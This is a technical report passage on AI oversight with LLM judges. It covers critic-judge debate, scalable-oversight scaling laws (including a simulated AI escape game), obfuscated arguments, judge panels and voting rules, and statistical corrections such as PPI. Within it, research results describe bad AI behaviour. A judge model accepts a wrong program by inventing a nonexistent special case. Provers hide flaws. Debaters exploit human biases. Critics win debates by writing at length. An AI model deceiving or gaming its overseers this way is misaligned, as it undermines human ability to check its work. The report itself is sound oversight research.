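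To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the successful pairs, judges did their own checking in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No person has confirmed these ratings, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large for a small labelling error to explain.

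In one transcript, gpt-oss-20B judged a program without checking the critic's objection. The program should have printed 1 for an input of 0, but it printed 4. The critic named this input but was wrong about what the program would print. The judge could have found the error by tracing three lines of code. Instead, it replied that the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

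It is less clear how much independent checking the successful judges did. In the follow-up post, Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly approving whatever the critic said. If so, a grader could use the critic's verdict directly, without running the judge. A separate judge is useful only if it catches some of the critic's mistakes, or if there is a reason not to trust the critic with the final decision.

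The results suggest a rule, but five pairs are too few to establish it. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the results can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The critic and judge always came from the same developer, and usually from the same model family, which makes them more likely to share blind spots.

The experiments are also limited to tasks where a program could check whether each answer was correct. A critic can object to code by giving a single input on which it fails, but an objection to a research plan is rarely that easy to confirm. Elasky and colleagues say they have not tested whether the method works on tasks like writing a research plan.

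### Earlier experiments and wider capability gaps

OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and experiments since then have had mixed results. Khan and others (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and others (2024) found smaller and less consistent gains for weak judges that had the same information as the debaters. This suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, not from better checking.

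Recent results are still mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue assigned sides of questions about little-known technologies. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their initial accuracy was low partly by design, since about half of them began with a false belief about the topic.

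Among AI judges that were not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma's drop fits the finding that very weak judges make poor use of arguments, although the debaters were also assigned sides, so one of them was always arguing for something false.

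Human judges can be misled as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 121 of 196 judges chose the debater whose argument exploited a cognitive bias.

Very weak judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they argue. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models resolve their disagreement step by step before the judge decided. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. The comparison used arguments from only one pair of models.

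Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows. They measured general ability by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

A model with a 400-point lead in general rating should win about 91% of direct comparisons. But skill in a particular oversight task can rise faster or slower than general ability, so Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play four games and fitted a separate curve for each role. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general rating, using a chain of intermediate overseers where that helped.

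The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% for finding a flaw planted in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI. Success generally fell further as the gap widened. The debate figure is barely better than guessing, since a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. These are extrapolations from simple games with older models, so the exact percentages shouldn't guide the choice of a judge. But they show why a method that works across a gap of ten points in solve rate may fail across a much larger one.

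### Flaws that nobody can locate

A critic is only useful if it can point to the flaw. Debate is supposed to make this possible for long answers by narrowing the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The task model defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, which calls a software library. The task model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version is different, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

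This method fails if the task model can split a wrong argument into parts that are all too difficult to check. The critic may know that the conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one part is wrong, but if it can't say which, it has no specific error to show the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and report that it arose naturally in experiments by Barnes (2020).

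The proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. The task model, now called the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that smaller claim until they reach a question the judge can answer directly. If neither side can locate a mistake, the estimator wins, so a prover that hides a flaw too well loses because it can't show which of the estimator's probabilities are wrong.

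The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all true and all necessary. An estimator that gives each step a 99% chance, independently of the others, gives the conclusion only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). The prover can hardly win by arguing that 99% should have been 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

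An honest prover with a stable argument can provably win. An honest estimator can also provably win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power, even if the argument is unstable. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 version fixes by changing the definition of stability. These results are about idealized debaters and don't show that a language model can produce suitable probabilities. For a grader, the protocol would lower the true positive rate on tasks whose correct answers depend on long, delicate chains of reasoning.

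### Testing the critic before paying for it

It takes fairly little work to test whether a critic is likely to help. The grader takes outputs from the task model that already have expert labels, asks the critic whether each one is correct, without any debate, and compares the critic's TPR and TNR with those of the judge alone. If the critic is no better, there is little reason to go further. This test would have ruled out debate for the gpt-oss pair on code.

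If the critic is better, the next step is to show its critiques to the judge and count the judge's errors again. TNR should rise without a large fall in TPR. The grader should look separately at the outputs on which the critic was wrong, because a judge that follows the critic on nearly all of them adds almost nothing to the critic's verdict.

The critic's instructions can make the judge's work easier. Elasky and colleagues recommend asking for objections the judge can test, such as an input that makes a program fail, and letting the critic agree when it finds no flaw. A word limit is also sensible. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), critics trained without a word limit learned to win almost every debate by writing at length.

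The expert labels also need checking, because a good critic can appear to fail when the labels are wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, debate seemed to make the judge accept 90% of wrong answers, compared with 30% when it judged alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty task descriptions and tests, and an automated review flagged at least one problem in 57% of the tasks. One description asked for every day from a start date to an end date, inclusive, but the test expected one day fewer, so a critic that defended the correct program would have counted as wrong.

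## Repeating verdicts, varying prompts and pooling judges

A critic gives the judge new information. A simpler approach is to collect more verdicts, from the same judge or from several, and average them or take a vote. Averaging reduces random error, which changes each time the judge scores the same output. It does not reduce systematic error, which recurs in every verdict, as when a judge always overlooks a certain mistake or marks every answer too generously.

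### How much repeats reduce random error

Suppose a judge scores n outputs k times each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance of the mean score is

variance = (between-output variance + repeat variance / k) / n

Between-output variance measures how much typical scores differ from one output to another. Repeat variance measures how much the judge's scores differ when it scores the same output more than once.

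Suppose the standard deviation is 0.22 between outputs and 0.08 between repeated verdicts on the same output, so the variances are 0.0484 and 0.0064. With 100 outputs judged once each, the variance of the mean is 0.0548/100, and the standard error is 0.0234. With three verdicts each, the variance is 0.0505/100, and the standard error is 0.0225. Tripling the number of judge calls therefore reduces the variance by only about 8%, and no number of repeats could reduce it by more than 12%. Using the same 300 calls on 300 different outputs would cut it by two thirds, but the grader would need 200 more tasks and would have to pay to run the task model on them.

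These proportions are realistic for some tasks. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of the variance and repeats for 7.8%, almost the same ratio as in the example. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and repeats accounted for 44.7% of the variance. There, three repeats would cut the variance of the mean by about 30%. A grader can tell which case applies by judging a few dozen outputs three times each. More repeats have little effect once the repeat variance divided by k is much smaller than the between-output variance. This rule comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which gave it for repeated answers from a task model.

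Lowering the judge's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its text, also makes repeated verdicts more alike. When Sunkavalli lowered it from 0.7 to zero, the variance between repeats fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge. Average scores moved by at most nine points on a 1,000-point scale, so the judges were about as harsh as before.

A majority vote is the usual way to combine pass-or-fail verdicts, but it can make errors more likely. If a judge accepts a particular wrong output 70% of the time, the majority of three verdicts accepts it 78% of the time, and the majority of a hundred almost always does. Voting helps only on outputs that the judge gets right more than half the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs of answers. The small model Qwen3-1.7B chose the better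 answer 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Its errors were nearly the same in every repeat.

### The error that more outputs do not reduce

The formula applies to one judge with one prompt, and does not measure how far that judge's average is from the truth. In Sunkavalli's study, the most lenient judge scored the essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and the harshest scored them 189 points below. Correlation alone would not have revealed this 219-point difference, because all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Using more essays would have given a more precise estimate of each judge's average, but would not have brought that average closer to the human one.

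*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes the choice of judge and prompt in the margin of error. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences between three judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreement between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and variation between repeated verdicts added less than 0.5%. Messing estimated that, compared with a single judge and prompt, using three prompts and three judges without repeats would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of a single judge and prompt.

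Using several judges makes more sense for essays or borderline safety cases than for questions with good reference answers, where the judges in Lin's exam study hardly differed.

### Why a stable judge can be useless

Self-consistency, the share of outputs on which a judge repeats its verdict, is easy to measure because it requires no expert labels. It is also easy to mistake for accuracy. A judge that gives every answer 0.85 is perfectly self-consistent, yet its scores contain no information about the answers. Its average would be correct for a model that is right 85% of the time, but it would give the same score to a model that is right 20% of the time.

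A judge can repeat its scores almost every time and still judge poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B scored each response three times and gave the same score every time for 97.3% of them, but its scores for mathematics had a correlation of only 0.026 with human ratings. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its scores for fewer responses (92.3%), but its mathematics scores had a higher correlation with human ratings (0.506). *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had repeat reliability above 0.95 but strongly preferred answers in one position. Across pairs shown in both orders, Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

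A better test of a judge is to change the answer as well as repeat the question. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measures how steady judges are when something irrelevant changes and how much they respond when the quality they are judging changes. Very steady judges scored 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for responsiveness. A grader can run a simple version by adding a serious error to some good answers and checking whether the scores fall. A judge that gives every answer 0.85 would fail this test, but passing it doesn't show that a judge can catch the errors a strong model makes on its own.

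Low self-consistency is still a useful warning, since a judge that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench. Close comparisons are especially unstable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues had judges compare six answers written by the same model, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best judges they tested, contradicted themselves on nearly a quarter of the difficult pairs. A judge makes the same kind of comparison when it picks the best of several drafts.

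### Small and large judges on olympiad proofs

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and self-consistency of two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models, gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The models judged model-written proofs for olympiad-level problems from three datasets, IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench, without a reference solution. Human experts had graded every proof. On the two datasets with marks from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct.

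Each judge used three prompts, taken from earlier work on these datasets. One gave few instructions, one required a strict check of every step, and one used a grading rubric. To measure self-consistency, the researchers asked for a verdict three times with the same prompt and counted the proofs on which all three verdicts agreed.

Naik and colleagues report that the smaller models trailed the frontier models by up to about 10 points in accuracy, compared with up to about 25 points in self-consistency. Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets and prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort. More reasoning effort made the judges more consistent.

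A frontier judge with an unsuitable prompt can do worse than a small judge with a good one. The strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points at high reasoning effort, because it led the judge to reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge checking one step at a time can miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent gap.

The paper treats a flawed proof as the positive case, while this report treats a correct proof as the positive case. A "false negative" in the paper is therefore a flawed proof that the judge accepts, so the paper's false negative rate is 1 − TNR and its false positive rate is 1 − TPR. The smaller models accepted more flawed proofs than the frontier models did, with a TNR 13.3 points lower on average, but they recognized correct proofs about as well, with a TPR that differed by only 1.1 points.

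Sometimes a judge repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and approved it. In other cases it noticed a missing argument, supplied one itself and gave the proof credit for it. To find out whether small models could detect these errors at all, the researchers had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for better prompts using 140 flawed proofs, and it produced 12. With one of them, the judge has to repair the proof and reject it if it needs real repairs, which makes use of the judge's tendency to fill gaps. For 137 of the 140 proofs, at least one prompt led gpt-oss-120B to the right error, according to labels written by another model, GPT-5 Mini. The researchers checked only 15 of those labels by hand. No single prompt came close to this total, and the most sceptical one found 108.

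Some of the 12 prompts made the judge reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so a grader that ran all 12 and rejected a proof whenever one of them led to an objection would reject many correct proofs.

### An ensemble of 12 calls

Naik and colleagues therefore searched again, this time for prompts and a voting rule that would maximize balanced accuracy. The resulting ensemble calls the same model 12 times. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialized one, for example to check the steps in order, compare what the proof shows with what the problem asks, or confirm that every theorem's conditions hold. The ensemble accepts a proof if the model accepts it in at least 8 of the 12 calls.

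Five rejections are therefore enough to reject a proof, so the five general calls can reject one without any specialized call if all five vote to reject. Even if all seven specialized calls accept a proof, it still needs at least one general call to accept it.

Naik and colleagues report that their ensemble improved on each small model's best single prompt by up to 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 in self-consistency. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B rose from 75.5% to 85.2% in balanced accuracy and from 76.8% to 92.0% in self-consistency. The gain in balanced accuracy is 9.7 points, which is more than the reported maximum, and it put the model above both frontier models on that measure. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with the ensemble had true positive and true negative rates of about 0.86. Its true negative rate matched that of Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort but was below GPT-5.2's 0.95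 at high effort.

The improvement depended on using different prompts. When the researchers ran the best single prompt 12 times and chose the most favourable threshold afterwards, it was less accurate and less consistent than the ensemble. On a doubtful proof, each repeat is close to a coin toss, so the number of acceptances can fall on either side of the threshold. Combining all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as the original prompt.

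The search used proofs from IMO-GradingBench, so the gains on the other two datasets are better evidence than the gains on that one. The search also used only gpt-oss-120B, but the other small models improved too, which suggests that the prompts address common weaknesses. However, the search depended on hundreds of human-graded proofs, and a different kind of task would need a new set of human-graded examples. The ensemble may not save money. At the Anthropic prices given earlier, 12 calls to the small model would cost 50% more than one call to the large model, if every call were the same length.

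Prompts have a smaller effect on accuracy when the judge has the right answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge 600 exam answers with the correct answers provided, and changing the prompt moved accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. But the prompt did change which mistakes the judges made. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81.3% of their errors with a minimal prompt and only 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Some of the labels came from agreement among the same judges, so the accuracy figures are less certain than they look. Still, a grader who rewrites a prompt should measure TPR and TNR again, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

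### Panels of different judges

A panel replaces repeats of one judge with verdicts from several models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of outputs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three judges each err on 20% of outputs and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. If all three err on the same outputs, the majority is wrong on 20% and the extra judges add nothing. A panel can also be worse than its members. If each pair of judges is wrong together on a separate 10% of outputs, each judge errs on 20%, but the majority errs on 30%.

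Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much errors overlap in a panel of nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority opinion of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, then used the average to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

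effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6 (1/0.391).

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, far below the 94% Kohli estimated for independent judges. Its best member scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, with a correlation of 0.603. Having the judges reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. More elaborate voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap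 between the panel and independent judges.

Some of the overlap in the models' errors may come from the labels. People often disagreed about these sentences, so if all nine models share a defensible minority reading, they all count as wrong. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a set of answer pairs with fixed labels.

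Comparing a panel with the best judge is also somewhat unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires expert labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on the main task, 4.5 points below the panel. A panel is a reasonable protection against choosing a bad judge when there are no labels, but someone who has labels may do better by using them to choose a single good judge.

Panels have done better at correcting differences in leniency. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three different models' ratings of the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, the average distance from the human ratings fell by 35–37%. If the models' biases were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would be about 42%. Averaging works when some judges are generous and others harsh, but in Sunkavalli's study, 11 of the 12 judges were harsher than the human markers, so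 averaging all 12 would have left the scores about 88 points too low.

The judges on a panel can also share a bias towards particular task models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar two models are by how much their answers overlap, including their wrong answers, beyond the overlap expected by chance given their accuracies. Nine judges then graded other models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions, without reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this remained true after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

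The effect was larger for small judges. It also appeared between models from different families, so leaving the task model's own family out of the panel is sensible but not sufficient. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, replacing a panel's members with better models will make each vote more accurate but will make the votes less independent.

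### Letting a minority reject an answer

The voting rule matters most when judges tend to be too lenient. Suppose each judge rejects only 25% of wrong answers. A majority vote of three independent judges then rejects about 16%, because at least two of them have to reject the same answer. Majority voting strengthens whatever most judges already tend to do, including missing errors.

Another option is to reject an answer when a minority objects. This table shows three independent judges, each with the TPR of 0.90 and TNR of 0.60 from the earlier example of 100 outputs:

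| Rule | TPR | TNR | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Majority of three | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Any one of three can reject | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The veto catches far more wrong answers but also rejects more than a quarter of correct ones. If the judges always made errors on the same answers, the other two rows would match the first.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared a majority vote with a minority veto, using 14 judges to assess feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges had a true positive rate (TPR) above 96% but a true negative rate (TNR) below 25%. The majority vote had a TNR of 19.2%. The veto, which rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges did, raised TNR to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%. Across the six task models with human labels, the largest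 error in estimated accuracy was 4.8 points with the majority vote and 2.8 with the veto. The veto was also less sensitive to missing verdicts, which made up 9.7% of the total before the researchers repaired the data. Without those repairs, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points.

The panel still missed more than two thirds of the wrong feedback. Its estimates were close mainly because about 92.5% of the feedback was valid. At that accuracy, the veto wrongly accepts about 5.2% of all outputs and wrongly rejects about 4.2%, so the errors nearly cancel. With the same TPR and TNR, a task model that was right only 70% of the time would score about 88%.

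Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of rejections, and they tested the rule on the same six task models they had used to choose that number. A grader who uses a veto should choose the number on one set of labelled outputs and measure TPR and TNR on another.

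## Correcting scores with expert labels

Better prompts and panels reduce a judge's errors, but any remaining bias still affects the published score. A grader with some expert labels can estimate this bias and remove it from the score. The correction doesn't change individual verdicts, so it helps with measuring a model but not with choosing between two answers.

The corrections below use two sets of outputs from the same task model. The judge scores both sets, and experts score only the smaller one, called the calibration set.

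### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. It rearranges the earlier formula for the reported pass rate:

true accuracy = (pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.60 accepts 78.5% of a model's outputs. The estimated share of correct outputs is (0.785 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.385/0.55 = 0.70. This judge would accept 40% of the outputs if they were all wrong and 95% if they were all correct, and 78.5% is 70% of the way from 40% to 95%.

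The denominator is Youden's J, which is small for a weak judge, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the other numbers. If the judge's TNR were 0.50, the true accuracy would be 63%, and if it were 0.70, 75%. A J near zero makes the formula useless. Any pass rate below 40% would give this model a negative accuracy, which is impossible.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in all three inputs. If the calibration set contains m₁ correct and m₀ wrong outputs, and the judge alone scores another n, the variance of the estimated accuracy a is

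variance = [pass rate × (1 − pass rate)/n + (1 − a)² × TNR × (1 − TNR)/m₀ + a² × TPR × (1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

and the 95% interval is a ± 1.96 × √variance. Before using the formula, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind TPR and TNR, and about two of each to the count behind the pass rate. Without this step, a judge that caught ten wrong outputs out of ten would appear to have a TNR of exactly 1, with no uncertainty.

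The example has 2,000 unlabelled outputs and 200 labelled ones, of which 140 are correct and 60 wrong. The margin is about 8.8 points either way, leaving out the small adjustments. The 60 wrong outputs account for 59% of the variance and the 2,000 unlabelled outputs for 14%, so running the judge on more outputs would barely narrow the margin.

In simulations with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, Lee and colleagues found that their interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

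### Choosing how many correct and wrong outputs to label

Because correct and wrong outputs contribute differently to the variance, Lee and colleagues propose choosing their numbers deliberately. The grader labels a small pilot set, for example ten outputs of each kind, makes rough estimates of TPR and TNR, and then aims for

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/pass rate − 1) × √((1 − TNR)/(1 − TPR))

In the example, this ratio is 0.274 × √8, or about 0.77, so 200 labels would cover 87 wrong outputs and 113 correct ones. The margin would fall from 8.8 to 8.3 points. The rule is an approximation for judges whose two rates are both close to 1, and an even split would work just as well here.

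With 30% of the outputs wrong, however, experts would have to label about 290 to find 87 wrong ones. The rule therefore saves their time only if the grader can find wrong outputs some other way. Searching among the outputs the judge rejected would not work, because it would inflate the TNR.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the score without estimating TPR or TNR. It measures the average gap between the expert and the judge on the labelled outputs and adds this gap to the judge's average on the unlabelled ones:

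corrected accuracy = judge's average on unlabelled outputs + average of (expert − judge) on labelled outputs

Suppose the experts accept 140 of the 200 labelled outputs and the judge accepts 157. The average gap is (140 − 157)/200 = −0.085. If the judge accepts 78.5% of the unlabelled outputs, the corrected accuracy is 0.785 − 0.085 = 0.70. The same calculation works for scores if the experts and the judge use the same scale.

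Plain PPI can be less precise than the labels alone when the judge is poor, because it adds the judge's noise to the estimate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a tuning parameter, λ, which sets how much the judge counts:

corrected accuracy = experts' average on labelled outputs + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs)

With λ = 0 the formula doesn't use the judge's scores, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. In this form, the formula uses the judge's scores to estimate whether the labelled sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose the experts accept 68% of the labelled sample, while the judge accepts 75.5% of it and 78.5% of the unlabelled work. The sample was probably a little harder than the rest, so with λ = 0.62 the estimate rises by 0.62 × 3 points, to 69.9%.

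The best value of λ is the covariance between the experts' and the judge's verdicts, divided by (1 + m/n) times the variance of the judge's verdicts, where m is the number of labelled outputs. In the example, it is 0.62. A grader has to estimate λ from the labelled outputs. In large samples, the resulting score estimate is essentially never worse than the estimate from either plain PPI or the labels alone.

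These are the margins for the example, with 200 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled outputs:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 78.5% | ±1.8 |
| The 200 expert labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 70% | ±8.8 |
| PPI | 70% | ±5.6 |
| PPI++ | 70% | ±5.2 |

The uncorrected score has by far the smallest margin, but it is 8.5 points too high. Rogan-Gladen does worse than averaging the expert labels without the judge. It uses the calibration set only to estimate TPR and TNR, and leaves out the share of outputs that were correct (140 of 200), which is itself a good estimate of the accuracy.

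### Which correction to use

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, optimally tuned PPI++ has the lowest variance possible for a method of this general type. When the simulated judge had a TPR and TNR of 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

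They then tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena. For three pairs of models, each with 414 to 494 votes, they treated a random 10% of the votes as labels and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 predict the rest. The 90% intervals from PPI++ had average widths of 0.27–0.30, compared with 0.35–0.44 for plain PPI and 0.76–0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. Win rates range from 0 to 1, so the Rogan-Gladen intervals were almost uninformative.

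PPI++ is the better correction, but that doesn't show the judges were worth using. The standard formula gives an interval about 0.25 wide from the 41 to 49 labels alone. The correction removed the judge's bias, which was sometimes so large that the uncorrected interval never contained the true win rate, but it didn't reduce the number of labels needed. With J between 0.14 and 0.46, the judges' verdicts added little information to the labels.

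Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the share of correct outputs differs between the calibration set and the set being scored. Suppose a grader builds a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs. The judge from the example accepts 95 + 40 = 135 of them, so the average gap is (100 − 135)/200 = −0.175, and PPI gives 0.785 − 0.175 = 0.61. Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.70, because TPR and TNR do not depend on the share of correct outputs.

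PPI++ is the better choice when the labelled outputs are a random sample of those being scored, and Rogan-Gladen is an option when they aren't. If the experts haven't started labelling, a random sample takes no extra work and is the safer plan. Rogan-Gladen requires the judge to have the same TPR and TNR on the labelled outputs as on those being scored, an assumption that often fails when the two sets come from different task models.

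If the judge gives ratings, for example from 1 to 5, plain PPI and PPI++ don't make full use of them. Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals by replacing each rating with an estimate of the experts' average score for work that received that rating. This helps most when the ratings are unevenly spaced, so that the step from 4 to 5 means much more to an expert than the step from 1 to 2.

### How many labels a judge saves

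The value of a judge in PPI++ depends on how well its verdicts predict the experts'. Suppose the unlabelled set is so large that the grader knows the judge's pass rate exactly. Then the variance of the corrected accuracy is

[Var(expert) − 2λ × Cov(expert, judge) + λ² × Var(judge)] / m

This is smallest when λ = Cov(expert, judge)/Var(judge), and substituting that value gives

Var(expert) × (1 − ρ²) / m

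where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. With labels alone, the variance would be Var(expert)/m. Using the judge is therefore equivalent to having more labels, by a factor of

sample efficiency factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The quantity ρ² is the share of the variation in the experts' verdicts that the judge can predict. The judge can measure that share on as many outputs as it likes, but only the experts can measure the rest. With a limited number of unlabelled outputs the factor is smaller, so 1/(1 − ρ²) is an upper limit. For pass-or-fail verdicts, ρ² follows from the true accuracy a, the pass rate p and J:

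ρ² = J² × a(1 − a) / (p(1 − p))

If a task model has a true accuracy of 0.85 and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.50, the judge's pass rate is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.84. Then ρ² = 0.16 × 0.1275/0.1344 = 0.152, and the factor is 1/(1 − 0.152) = 1.18. Without a judge, estimating the accuracy to within 2 points either way with 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.1275/0.02², or about 1,225, labels. With the judge, it takes about 1,040 if there are unlimited unlabelled outputs, or about 1,060 if there are 10,000.

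Here are some other judges of the same task model:

| TPR | TNR | Agreement | Factor | Labels for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | – | 1 | 1,225 |
| 0.96 | 0.19 | 84% | 1.05 | 1,165 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 84% | 1.18 | 1,040 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 93% | 2.11 | 580 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 98% | 8.25 | 150 |

A judge saves few expert labels unless it is very good. Agreement with the experts is again a poor guide to the savings. The first two judges in the table both agree with the experts on 84% of outputs, but the first saves 60 labels and the second saves 185.

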